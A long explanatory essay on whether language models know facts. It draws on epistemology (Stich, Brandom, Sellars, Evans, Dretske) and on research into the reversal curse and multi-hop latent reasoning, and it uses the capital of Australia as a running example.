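Calderon and colleagues themselves compare this to having a word on the tip of the tongue, though they don't claim that models remember as people do. A model that can't name a capital at once but succeeds after writing out some reasoning resembles the woman, because everything it uses comes from its own weights. A model that searches the web instead resembles the neighbour.

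People with a word on the tip of their tongue often need only a hint to recall it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested hints on 16 models. When a model answered a question wrongly, the researchers gave it the first token of the right answer and let it continue. On English tests, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in answers longer than one token, while random or wrong beginnings didn't help.

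A first token can reveal a lot about the answer. Someone who has merely heard of Canberra could guess it from "Can" and knowing that the answer is an Australian city. The researchers therefore ran a control to separate recognition from the information in the hint. They found that models could recognise correct beginnings they had failed to produce, but rarely found these beginnings unaided. A person who could never name the capital unless someone else started the word would have a weaker claim to know it than the woman who found it herself.

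A fact that only a probe can detect is more like a fact in the encyclopedia. Suppose a scanner could read "Canberra" from the brain of a man who always answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, plans his trips accordingly and doesn't recognise the right answer when he hears it. The scanner's operator could learn the capital from him, but it would be odd to say that the man knew it.

### What access does knowledge require?

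None of the main accounts of knowledge requires a knower to produce a fact instantly. On the traditional analysis, the woman's belief that Canberra is the capital is a standing state, so she can still hold it while she tries to recall the word. A model that needs a few lines of reasoning to name a capital could have such a belief too. An internalist also requires access to the reasons for the belief, which finding the word "Canberra" doesn't provide.

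The accounts of belief differ more over facts that rarely surface. On the representational view, a hidden record that Olympia is Washington's capital could be part of a belief only if it helps guide what the model does, and it doesn't if the model always answers "Seattle." On the dispositional view, much depends on how many situations bring the fact out. A model that can name someone's employer only while reciting the original biography has very few of the dispositions of a person who knows that fact. Like Schwitzgebel's pupil with her date for Plymouth Rock, it is at best an in-between case of belief.

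For a reliabilist, storage matters because of the beliefs it produces. Even a perfectly accurate record gives a reliabilist nothing to assess if it never produces a belief, and if the model believes its answer "Seattle", that belief is false even though the record is accurate. When a model reaches the right answer by reasoning, the relevant success rate is how often it is right when it reasons this way, not how often its first guesses are right.

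Ability accounts require the most access, since they hold that knowing a fact means being able to use it. They can still allow for temporary obstacles, such as a pianist's broken wrist or a word on the tip of the tongue. If a model recovers the fact through its own reasoning, its earlier failure to use the fact can be put down to such an obstacle. It is hard to explain the failure this way if the model never answers any ordinary question about the fact correctly and the stored fact has no effect on anything else it writes.

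A leading model has none of these difficulties with the capital of Australia. It can link Canberra and Australia at once, in either direction and however the user words the question. The accounts could disagree about Palau, whose capital is Ngerulmud. If a model can pick Ngerulmud from a list but can't name it without the list, a dispositionalist can say that it partly knows the capital, while a defender of the ability view would have to ask what else the model can do with the fact.

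## Does knowing a fact require being able to draw conclusions from it?

Suppose a model can pick Ngerulmud from a list when a user asks for the capital of Palau, but can do nothing else with that fact. It doesn't conclude that Ngerulmud is in Palau, or that the country's president probably works there. Some philosophers would say that the model doesn't know the fact, because they think knowledge depends on inference. People often confuse four different claims about how knowledge depends on inference. The table applies each claim to a woman who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

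| Claim | What it demands of her |
|---|---|
| Knowledge must come from inference | she worked out that Canberra is the capital from something else |
| A belief must have an inferential role | she can draw some conclusions from it, and some things would count for or against it |
| A knower must be able to give reasons | she can say why she thinks so |
| A knower must know everything that follows | she knows every consequence of it, however remote |

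A good argument against one of these claims may not count against the others. For example, an infant who can't give reasons for anything might still draw conclusions.

### Knowledge that nobody inferred

A farmer who sees a pig a few metres away knows that there is a pig nearby, and she doesn't seem to have inferred this from anything. Stephen Stich (1978) uses this example in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* when setting out an old argument that some beliefs can't come from inference. If every belief were inferred from an earlier one, the chain would go back for ever or run in a circle. Philosophers disagree about which beliefs start the chain. The traditional answer was beliefs about one's own mind, such as "I seem to see a pig", while others include beliefs about the pig. Either way, if only inferred beliefs could be knowledge, the beliefs at the start of the chain wouldn't be knowledge,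 and it is hard to see how beliefs inferred from them could be.

Human memory is also evidence against the claim. The woman who learned at school that Canberra is Australia's capital just remembers it when someone asks. So if a network recalls the capital instead of inferring it, that is no reason to deny that the network knows it.

Gilbert Harman thought that even seeing involves inference. The brain uses clues such as overlapping surfaces to determine how far away a thing is, and Harman found it natural to say that it infers the distance, as people say that computers infer things. Stich replied that the process must resemble ordinary inference, however natural the word sounds, and that only research can show whether it does. If we counted all such processing as inference, a network would meet the requirement to draw conclusions whenever it ran. Engineers call every run of a trained network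 "inference", so their use of the word is not evidence that the network reasons.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars accepted that people don't infer what they observe, but argued that observation depends on other knowledge, so nobody could know just one fact. On his account, someone who looks at a leaf and reports "This is green" expresses knowledge only if she also knows that such reports are a reliable sign of green things in normal light.

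This seems to make it impossible to start, because to know that her reports are reliable, a child would need earlier observations, which would have needed still earlier ones. Sellars answered that the child first picks up the habit of saying "green" at the right times, without yet knowing that anything is green. Later she remembers those occasions and can cite them as evidence that her reports are reliable. She now knows that the leaf was green, although she didn't know it at the time. On this account, a child comes to know many things at about the same time.

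### The parrot, the toddler and Mrs T

The claim that a belief needs an inferential role is more plausible. Robert Brandom (1995), in *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons*, imagines a parrot that squawks "that's red" whenever it sees something red. A person who says the same thing on the same occasions is no more reliable, but she can tell what follows from a thing's being red and what would be evidence for it. Brandom thinks that having the concept of red takes this ability. The parrot lacks the concept, so its squawk doesn't express a belief, and without a belief it has no knowledge. Wanderer (2008), in *Parrots*, points out that John Locke also began his discussion of language with the difference between human talk and parrot talk.

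Brandom makes the same point about children. A twenty-month-old toddler says, "The house is on fire." His seven-year-old sister could say the same words, but she would know that the family was in danger and should get out, and that a kitchen full of smoke was evidence of a fire. Because the toddler knows none of this, Brandom says the toddler isn't claiming that the house is on fire.

Stich reaches a similar requirement by looking at information in people's heads that we would not call belief. An English speaker can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, so her brain presumably stores information about English grammar. Suppose it stores a certain rule, and she has read that if English has this rule, the linguist Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, though a linguist who believed that English had the rule would do so at once. The stored rule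 affects what she says about sentences, but it doesn't combine with the rest of what she thinks. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief. He calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because almost any belief can lead to almost any other when combined with suitable further beliefs.

If a network has a hidden record that Olympia is the capital of Washington state but always answers and plans as though the capital were Seattle, then by this standard the record is more like the grammar rule than a belief.

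Stich's second mark of belief is that people can normally become aware of what they believe. A later discussion with the same title as Stich's, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, separates the two marks. It describes someone who consciously judges that English has the rule, and believes that if it does, Chomsky is mistaken, but isn't disposed to infer that he is. I would say she believes English has the rule and is failing to think it through. So someone can believe something without being disposed to draw an obvious conclusion from it. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* also argues that even the states people express in words meet standards like Stich's only imperfectly.

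Losing all of a belief's connections is different. Stich's 1983 chapter *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief* describes Mrs T, who had worked for his family. As a young woman she was shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901, and in old age she gradually lost her memory. Shortly before her death she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she couldn't say whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she had died herself. Nearly everyone Stich asked said that she no longer believed McKinley had been assassinated.

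In his chapter, Stich asks readers to suppose that Mrs T had lost only memories and could reason as well as ever. If someone had restored her other beliefs, she would have drawn the usual conclusions about McKinley. She failed to draw them because she had nothing left to combine the sentence with. An inferential role therefore requires both an ability to infer and enough other beliefs to infer from. A leading language model has a great deal of information about Australia, so if it fails to draw conclusions from the fact that Canberra is the capital, it fails for a different reason than Mrs T did.

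### Thinking of Canberra in other ways

Gareth Evans proposed a related requirement in 1982, the generality constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can think that one thing has a certain property must also be able to think that it has any other property she has an idea of, and that other things have the first property. So if a child can think that Canberra is a capital and that Oslo is cold, she must also be able to think that Canberra is cold and that Oslo is a capital. If "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is just one long noise to her, she can't recombine its parts in this way.

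The constraint is about combining ideas, and a person could combine them freely without drawing any conclusions. Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, show that it also leaves open what sort of ability a thinker needs, what it takes to entertain a thought, and how many new combinations she must manage, such as whether someone who can think that two is prime must also be able to think that Caesar is prime. Ordinary people would probably fail the constraint if all three answers were strict, but it would require almost nothing if all three were lax. Evans allowed that it may be an ideal which human thought only roughly meets, and *The Generality of Particular Thought* defends a weaker version limited to a reasonable range of combinations.

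A language model can easily write that Oslo is a capital or that Canberra is cold. Whether this satisfies the constraint depends on what it takes to entertain a thought, since a parrot with a large enough repertoire could produce the same sentences. The model would provide better evidence if it handled the new combination sensibly, for example by working out what would change if Canberra were the capital of New Zealand.

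### Plovers, infants and doorbells

Animals are the main difficulty for Brandom's view. When an intruder approaches its nest, a piping plover may drag one wing as if it were broken and lead the intruder away, looking back to see whether the intruder is following. In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Hilary Kornblith argues that biologists can best explain such behaviour by attributing beliefs and knowledge to animals. He takes knowledge to be reliably produced true belief of a kind that helps an animal cope with its environment. On this view, the plover can know that a fox is near its nest without giving a reason for thinking so.

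Brandom allows that animals have something similar, which he calls beliefs\* and knowledge\*. (Schwitzgebel's belief\* is a different notion, which only sets consciousness aside.) But Brandom thinks these share only a reliable response with real belief and knowledge, which is all the parrot shares with the person. This underestimates the plover, because the parrot's response to red leads only to a squawk, whereas the plover combines information about where the fox is with information about where the nest is and what the fox is doing. Together these affect which way it runs, how far it goes and when it flies off.

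Some animals may also infer. Ancient writers credit the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus with the story of a hunting dog that comes to where three paths meet. It sniffs two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. Josep Call reported in 2004 that some great apes, after learning that one of two cups was empty, chose the other. An ape might only be avoiding the empty cup, but it would be strange to rule out inference just because apes can't talk.

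Infants are an even harder case for Brandom, because hardly anyone doubts that they know some things. A ten-month-old who watches her toy disappear under a cushion and then lifts the cushion seems to know where the toy is. It is easier to accept that she knows this and to require less of a belief than Brandom does. A belief has to combine with other information and affect what the believer does, but the believer needn't be able to make claims about it.

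Fred Dretske required even less. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), he held that a person knows something when the information that it is true causes her to believe it. The ring of a working doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door. If the ring causes her to believe this, she knows it, even if she has no reasons for her belief and no opinion about whether doorbells are reliable.

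Dretske still did not think that every instrument has knowledge. A thermometer reading carries the information that the room is at 20 degrees, but it also carries the information that the mercury has a certain volume, and the thermometer has no way to distinguish the two. A believer has a state that represents one of these facts in particular and guides behaviour accordingly.

Under his definition, a signal carries the information that Canberra is the capital only if the probability that it is, given the signal, is 1. Training text contains mistakes, so a network may never receive information in this sense. But teachers and atlases are sometimes wrong too, and on a strict reading most people wouldn't know the capital either. If we relax the definition enough to count schoolchildren as knowing things, it no longer gives us an obvious reason to exclude networks.

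### Must a knower be able to give reasons?

Sellars thought that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describing it. In that space, people justify what they say and are able to justify it. His account fits a witness in court well. If she says the car was green, the lawyers may ask how good the light was, and if she has no idea, the jury will probably decide she didn't know. The account fits less well with an adult who can name the capital of Australia but has forgotten who taught her.

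Brandom can allow that this adult knows, because he accepts that someone who generally uses reasons may know a particular fact without being able to give reasons for it. Elsewhere he grants that giving reasons is only one way to show that a true belief isn't true by accident. But he denies that reasons could be missing in every case, because he thinks a creature that could never treat one thing as a reason for another would have no beliefs, and so no reliable ones. He could therefore say that Mr Truetemp, the man with a thermometer implanted in his head, knows the temperature, but the thermometer does not.

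This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a reliable signal is enough for knowledge. But an animal or person can treat one thing as a reason for another without being able to state the reason. The dog in the story treats the lack of scent on two paths as a reason to take the third, though it can't tell anyone so. So one can accept that a belief needs an inferential role without requiring the believer to justify it aloud.

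### Nobody knows everything that follows

Crispin Sartwell, who defines knowledge as true belief, wrote that "no belief stands in isolation". His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody can believe this without some related beliefs, such as beliefs about what a prime number is. Mrs T's case supports him. Fierro and colleagues adapt his view to language models, but they require a believer to believe everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Nobody could meet that requirement, and it is stronger than Sartwell's claim that a believer must have some related beliefs.

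Every logical truth follows from any fact. So if knowing a fact required knowing all its consequences, nobody could know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without also knowing every truth of logic, including ones too long for anyone to read. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Likewise, anyone who knew the basic rules of arithmetic would have to know the prime factors of every thousand-digit number. Nobody does, so by this standard nobody would know even the basic rules.

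The principle that philosophers usually call closure is much weaker. It says that if someone knows one thing and competently deduces another from it, while still knowing the first, she comes to know the second too. It doesn't require her to know consequences she hasn't thought of. Most philosophers accept some version of closure, but Dretske didn't. In *Epistemic Operators* (1970), he described a man at a zoo who sees a zebra in a pen marked "Zebras". The man seems to know that it is a zebra. It follows that the animal isn't a mule cleverly painted with stripes, but he has done nothing to rule out a painted mule. Dretske concluded that the man knows it is a zebra but doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule. Defenders of closure reply that he knows both, or that once someone mentions painted mules he can't claim to know either. A similar worry arises about the possibility that the Australian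 government secretly moved the capital an hour ago. The woman and the network are in the same position there, so closure gives us no reason to treat them differently.

People shouldn't draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, even if they could. Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivia. From "Canberra is the capital of Australia" it follows that Canberra is the capital of Australia or the Moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could go after the "or". Someone who kept drawing these conclusions would have no time to use the original fact, for example when booking a flight.

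Harman also distinguished between what follows from a person's beliefs and what that person should infer. Suppose a man believes that the federal parliament sits in the capital and that the capital is Sydney. It follows that parliament sits in Sydney. But if he has just watched a live debate from the parliament building in Canberra, he should give up the belief about Sydney instead of accepting the conclusion. He can use logic to see that his beliefs can't all be true, but not to decide which one to drop.

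Small doubts also add up. Suppose a quiz player is 99 per cent sure of each of 195 capitals. Her answers together imply that all 195 are right. But if her mistakes are independent, the chance of this is 0.99 to the power of 195, or about 14 per cent. She would be unreasonable to believe that all her answers are right, although she may well know most of the capitals.

Fierro and colleagues describe a more realistic standard, called p-knowledge, which covers only relevant consequences and requires only that the knower probably gets them right. They admit that "relevant" could mean relevant to the fact itself or to a task. It seems fair to expect someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia to know which country Canberra is in. Whether she should also know where the High Court sits depends on what she needs the knowledge for, which would be different for a tourist and a lawyer.

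### Achilles and the tortoise

If a belief needs an inferential role, one might hope to supply it by adding more facts. Lewis Carroll's story *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why this can't work. Carroll used an argument about triangles, but the capital of Australia will do just as well. The tortoise accepts two statements:

(A) The federal parliament sits in the capital.

(B) The capital is Canberra.

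Achilles wants it to accept the conclusion:

(Z) The federal parliament sits in Canberra.

The tortoise says it doesn't yet see why it should. So Achilles asks it to accept another statement, (C): if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still doesn't accept Z. It points out that Achilles now relies on a further statement, (D): if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds D to the list, and the tortoise asks for the next one. However long the list grows, the tortoise can still refuse to accept Z.

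A person who reasons from A and B to Z must at some point simply draw the conclusion. Her ability to infer can't consist entirely in knowing more facts, because she would have to make inferences to use them. Brandom therefore calls the ability to tell what follows from what a practical know-how. Similarly, Sellars's observer may know that her reports of green are reliable, but she must also be able to apply that knowledge to the leaf in front of her.

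For a network, this means that developers can't guarantee inference by adding sentences such as C to the training text. The network might only store C and recite it when asked. But it may still be able to learn to infer from text. A child may learn to infer by hearing many arguments, without memorising a rule for each. Training on many arguments might similarly change how a network processes new ones, so that it gains an ability to infer and not just more sentences to recite.

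### Three children and a capital

Three children can illustrate the differences between these views. Tom can recite "Canberra is the capital of Australia", but he can't answer any question about it. Mia can recite it and say which country Canberra is in. Ruth can do both, and if she learns that parliaments usually sit in capitals, she can work out where the Australian parliament probably sits. Suppose all three learned the sentence from the same reliable teacher, so it isn't by luck that they learned a true one.

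| Someone who holds that | will say the first to know is | because |
|---|---|---|
| completing the sentence correctly is enough | Tom | he completes it |
| knowledge is information-caused belief (Dretske) or reliable true belief (Kornblith) | probably Mia | what she learned is about a city and a country, while Tom may have learned only some sounds |
| a thinker must be able to recombine ideas (Evans) | Mia, if she can also think of other cities as capitals | Tom can't take the sentence apart |
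| beliefs must combine with other beliefs (Stich) | Ruth, with Mia as a borderline case | Ruth can put the fact together with something new |
| a believer must know what follows from a claim and what would support it (Brandom) | Ruth, if she can also say what would count for or against it | drawing a conclusion is only part of this |
| a knower must recognise the authority of what she says (Sellars) | Ruth, but only if she also knows that her teacher is a reliable source | she has to be able to justify it |
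| a knower must know everything that follows | nobody | there is always a consequence she hasn't drawn |

Evans's constraint is a condition on having a thought, so meeting it wouldn't by itself give Mia knowledge. Sellars was writing about observation, and the table extends his condition to what people learn from others.

Mia's answer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because she may have memorised "Canberra is in Australia" as a second sentence, in which case she is only reciting, like Tom. To find out, one could tell her, or a network, that Blib is the capital of Blob and ask which country Blib is in, since neither can have memorised the answer.

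Ruth's conclusion doesn't follow logically from what she knows, because some parliaments sit outside the capital. The Dutch parliament, for example, is in The Hague, although the capital is Amsterdam. Closure therefore doesn't help describe what she can do. Most useful inferences, like hers, depend on background information. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad repeats an example of Brandom's in which someone says that a berry is red. The berry is probably ripe if it is a raspberry, but unripe if it is a blackberry.

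I think it's reasonable to start talking of knowledge somewhere between Mia and Ruth. Tom is too much like Mrs T. But if Mia understood about Blib and Blob, it would be harsh to say she doesn't know the capital of Australia just because she has never thought about parliaments.

### Do language models give and ask for reasons?

Language models can usually do what Ruth does in a case this simple, but experiments are needed to find out how reliably they do it with other facts. Philosophers who follow Sellars and Brandom disagree about whether this is enough for knowledge.

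Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that models have at least inferential semantics, meaning that they grasp how pieces of text bear on each other. A model that can tell that buying a car implies buying a vehicle must have some representation of cars as vehicles. He thinks one could deny this only by claiming that models have memorised every inference they make, but they handle text they have never seen and are too small to memorise all their training data. He adds that understanding requires a representation that covers a good part of everyday life, so a water clock doesn't understand time.

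*Language and Thought* (2025) similarly argues that models succeed at inference across many subjects by more than memorising, though it doesn't claim that they match people everywhere. These arguments are good replies to the comparison between a language model and Brandom's parrot, which can say only one thing about red. They don't settle how deeply models understand, because a model that hasn't memorised an inference may still rely on a crude pattern.

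Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, go further and recommend Brandom's theory as an account of how models produce meaning. The theory explains meaning through inference and social norms, so it doesn't require a model to have humanlike intentions. They suggest that people's ratings of a model's answers during training supply some of the norms. They admit that the theory fits awkwardly with networks that process numbers instead of words. Their claim that models work without representing the outside world is also hard to reconcile with the network that formed an internal representation of an Othello board.

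The opponents mostly don't deny that models produce sensible inferences. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, argues that models conform to the patterns of good inference without following its norms. In an example from Sellars, thunder regularly comes after lightning but isn't obeying a rule. Sambrotta says that adults who correct a child treat her as having made a commitment that she must answer for, whereas feedback in training only changes which words a model is likely to produce. He therefore calls a chatbot's statements simulations of assertion, and rejects the milder view that models are like children who have partly learned to assert things.

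*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly divides the labour between models, which generate possible moves in a conversation, and people, who decide what those moves count as. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau also thinks philosophers should worry less about whether a model's words refer to things and more about commitment and accountability. A model could refer to Canberra and still say false things about it.

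*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to describe what happens when a model states something more strongly than its evidence supports. Readers treat the statement as a safe premise for their own reasoning, and the mistake spreads to conclusions that nobody will hold the model responsible for.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That supports the view that people, not models, currently carry the commitments. But Brandom holds that commitments exist only once people treat each other as having them. If so, models could come to have commitments because people started treating them differently, even if nothing inside the network changed.

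In November 2025 Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It opposed a ban, partly because such companions could give lonely people "genuine comfort". He then told it to suppose that long-term studies had found that these companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model said that this conflicted with its earlier claim about comfort and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread, but it never plainly withdrew the claim. Muhammad concludes that it was better at describing how someone should revise a view than at revising its own.

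This was a single conversation with a model that Anthropic has since replaced. The result can be read more favorably to the model, because the studies were invented and a careful person might also have answered with "if". Muhammad raises the objection that people forget what they said and gloss over their reversals, and he concedes that his standard is strict.

A test about Canberra could avoid the invented evidence. Suppose a model has said that Canberra is Australia's capital but has also recommended a Sydney hotel as a short walk from the federal parliament, and the user points out the conflict. As with the hotel in Madrid or Barcelona, what the model does with the booking matters more than whether it admits the mistake. If it moves the whole itinerary to Canberra, it has done what we would expect of a person who took her own words seriously.

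Sambrotta could still call this a simulation, because nobody holds the model to account. But a castaway whom nobody will ever find isn't accountable to anyone either, and she still knows the capital of Australia. An inferentialist can reply that she learned to use reasons among other people before the shipwreck, but would then have to explain why a network that learned from people's arguments and corrections didn't learn what she did.

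## How well do networks draw conclusions from facts they have stored?

If a belief has to lead to further conclusions, what a network knows depends partly on what it can do with its stored facts. Researchers test this with conclusions so simple that people barely notice drawing them. They ask a model to reverse a fact or combine it with another, or they change a fact and check what else changes. In most of these tests, the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning.

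### Tom Cruise's mother

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. They then took the 1,573 child-parent pairs this produced and asked GPT-4 to name the child from the parent. It succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

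Sentences about the two probably mention Cruise first much more often than his mother, so GPT-4 may have had little chance to learn the fact in the other order. To test whether models can reverse a fact they learned in training, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences always put the description first for some people and the name first for others. Given a description, the largest model could name 96.7 per cent of the people whose description had come first, but none of those whose name had come first. For that second group, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Using larger models or rewording the training sentences in more ways didn't help, but models could easily reverse a sentence that was in the prompt.

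The likely explanation is that training only makes the next token more probable. Training on a sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington's name changes what the network predicts after her name, but doesn't require it to predict her name from the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified network, training on facts in one order leaves a block of weights at zero that the network would need to answer in the other order.

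Each of the invented descriptions fitted only one person, so reversing them was a valid inference, and GPT-3 failed to make it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every sentence should be reversed. For example, "Canberra is a city with cold winters" doesn't make "Canberra" the answer to every question about a city with cold winters.

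Changing the training can largely fix the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their usual order. Training a model to fill gaps in a text also helps. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained this way, correctly answered about 80 per cent of reversed questions about invented people, while Llama answered none.

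Models trained to restore hidden words are probably not inferring anything when they answer reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained two models this way and tested them on reversed questions about invented celebrities. The models scored 86.4 and 45 per cent, but both fell to zero if the training never hid the celebrity's name. They therefore needed practice at producing a name from a description. The models' internal activity for a fact was also far from their activity for its reverse, and the researchers found no simple rule that turned one into the other. They conclude that the models probably stored each fact twice, once for each direction.

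Leading models can recall the capital of Australia in either direction because the text they learn from says both that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Rarer facts are still harder to recall in reverse. Calderon and colleagues found that even GPT-5 had more trouble recalling a fact when the question reversed the order used in its source.

### Forwards and backwards in human memory

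People also remember better in one direction. Most of us can recite the alphabet forwards much faster than backwards, and psychologists have found a similar difference in experiments with memorised lists. A student of German may understand "Hauptstadt" whenever she reads it, but fail to think of it when she wants the German for "capital". We would still say she knows what "Hauptstadt" means.

Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in networks trained on facts about invented celebrities. Someone who has just read that Daphne Barrington directed a film can name its director a minute later. Other primates may be more like the networks. In *Brain mechanisms of reversible symbolic reference* (2023), Timo van Kerkoerle and colleagues taught people and monkeys pairs of stimuli, such as a picture and a sound, in a fixed order. Brain scans then showed signs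 of surprise at mismatched pairs, in either order for people but only in the learned order for monkeys.

The monkeys did apparently learn what came after a certain picture. Similarly, a model that can't reverse a sentence about Barrington may still know something about her, but it doesn't draw one of the first conclusions that a person would.

### The mother of the singer of "Superstition"

Combining two facts is slightly harder than reversing one. A model asked for the capital of the country whose largest city is Sydney has to identify the country as Australia, which researchers call the bridge entity.

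Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, gave networks prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked whether this wording made the network internally recall the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, and whether strengthening that recall helped it use what it had stored about his mother. For some types of question, they found signs of both steps in more than 80 per cent of prompts, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

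A right answer to a question about real people or places is weak evidence that a model combined two facts. Many pages mention Sydney, Canberra and the word "capital" together, so a model could name the capital of Sydney's country without using the fact that Sydney is in Australia. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They taught four models, including GPT-4o, 693 chains of two linked facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training also included two-step questions with their answers, so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. They then asked the models two-step questions about the other 243.

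The models could recall the individual facts, and they did well on the two-step questions when they wrote out the steps. Without writing out the steps, they did better than chance only when both facts had been in the same training document or were in the prompt. However, models that always read the two facts together might learn a direct link from Russ to Showing.

Balesni and colleagues found clearer evidence that a model can combine facts when only one of the facts was invented. They taught Llama 3 8B facts such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. Because Nadia doesn't exist, the model can't have memorised the answers. It was right about 20 per cent of the time without writing out any steps. It could answer only about 65 per cent of the questions when asked directly about Scala and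 the other real things, so its score was a little under a third of what was possible. Nobody has a good explanation of why one familiar fact helps so much.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic observed a model combining two real facts. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku internally represented Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that a more direct route from Dallas to Austin can work alongside the two-step route in the same network.

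Newer and much larger models still often fail to combine facts they have stored. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models in *ImplicitHop*, the largest with 2.8 trillion parameters. They turned off the models' written-out reasoning and asked questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?", which was typical. They counted a question only if the model could answer each part separately.

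| DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron | Two facts to combine | Six facts to combine |
|---|---|---|
| facts only in the weights | 37–64% right | 2–6% right |
| facts only in the prompt, under invented names | 100% right | 4–29% right |

Having the facts in the prompt therefore helps a lot with short chains. With six facts, it helped much more when the prompt used the real names, which let the models draw on their weights as well; they were then right 36 to 71 per cent of the time. Detkov and colleagues didn't test the leading closed models, which may do better. According to *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), splitting a multi-step question into single steps greatly helps models with up to 70 billion parameters but does little for frontier models. Frontier models may already link the steps internally, but they may also have memorised more of the answers.

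### Why a network can recall the first fact too late

A network runs its layers in a fixed order. Suppose it is asked for the capital of the country that Sydney is in, but it can look up Australia's capital only in layer 10 and doesn't identify the country as Australia until layer 20. By then it has passed the layer that could have supplied "Canberra", and it can't go back before producing a word.

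Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found some evidence of this in *Hopping Too Late*. They took the activity at one point in a network and inserted it into a different prompt, which made the model describe whatever the activity represented. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it answered wrongly despite having stored both facts. The delay was smaller in most of the other models, and in two of the six the bridge entity became readable slightly earlier when the model answered wrongly.

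They then moved activity from a later layer back to an earlier one and continued the run from there, which gave the network another chance to look up the second fact. This could correct up to 66 per cent of the failures. That figure is an upper limit because a failure counted as correctable if any choice of layers produced the right answer.

Timing can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the models that learned about Russ and Hay would have answered about half the questions correctly, because facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama 3 8B to learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, but the model still failed. They suggest that the network represents Hay one way when it is about to output her name, and needs a different representation to look up where she was born. Writing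 "Hay" solves this, because the network then reads the name like any other word.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in a small eight-layer network trained on invented symbols. The network learned to answer new two-step questions if its training had included other questions that used the second fact as a second step. It always failed if that fact had appeared in training only by itself. Its lower layers found the bridge entity in both cases, but its upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into a word, not to look up another fact.

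Zhang and colleagues then made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that activity passed through the same weights twice. With this change, the network could answer every kind of two-step question they tested. The original failure therefore came from how they had built and trained the network, and it doesn't show that networks in general can't combine facts.

Networks don't always seem to work through longer chains one step at a time. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3 8B on questions that combined four facts. When it answered correctly, they could read the final answer at about layer 4 on average, before the answer to the first step. They think the network retrieves many associated things early and selects among them later, rather than following the chain in order. They didn't find this reversed order in two-step questions.

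### Reading a fact and learning it

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model facts in its prompt with training it further on those facts. They used nonsense words so that models couldn't rely on what they had already learned. One statement was that femp are more dangerous than glon, which implies that glon are less dangerous than femp. Other statements described a hierarchy. For example, gruds are a type of abmes, so whatever is true of all abmes is true of gruds. Models generally drew more of these conclusions when the statements were in the prompt than when they had been trained on them.

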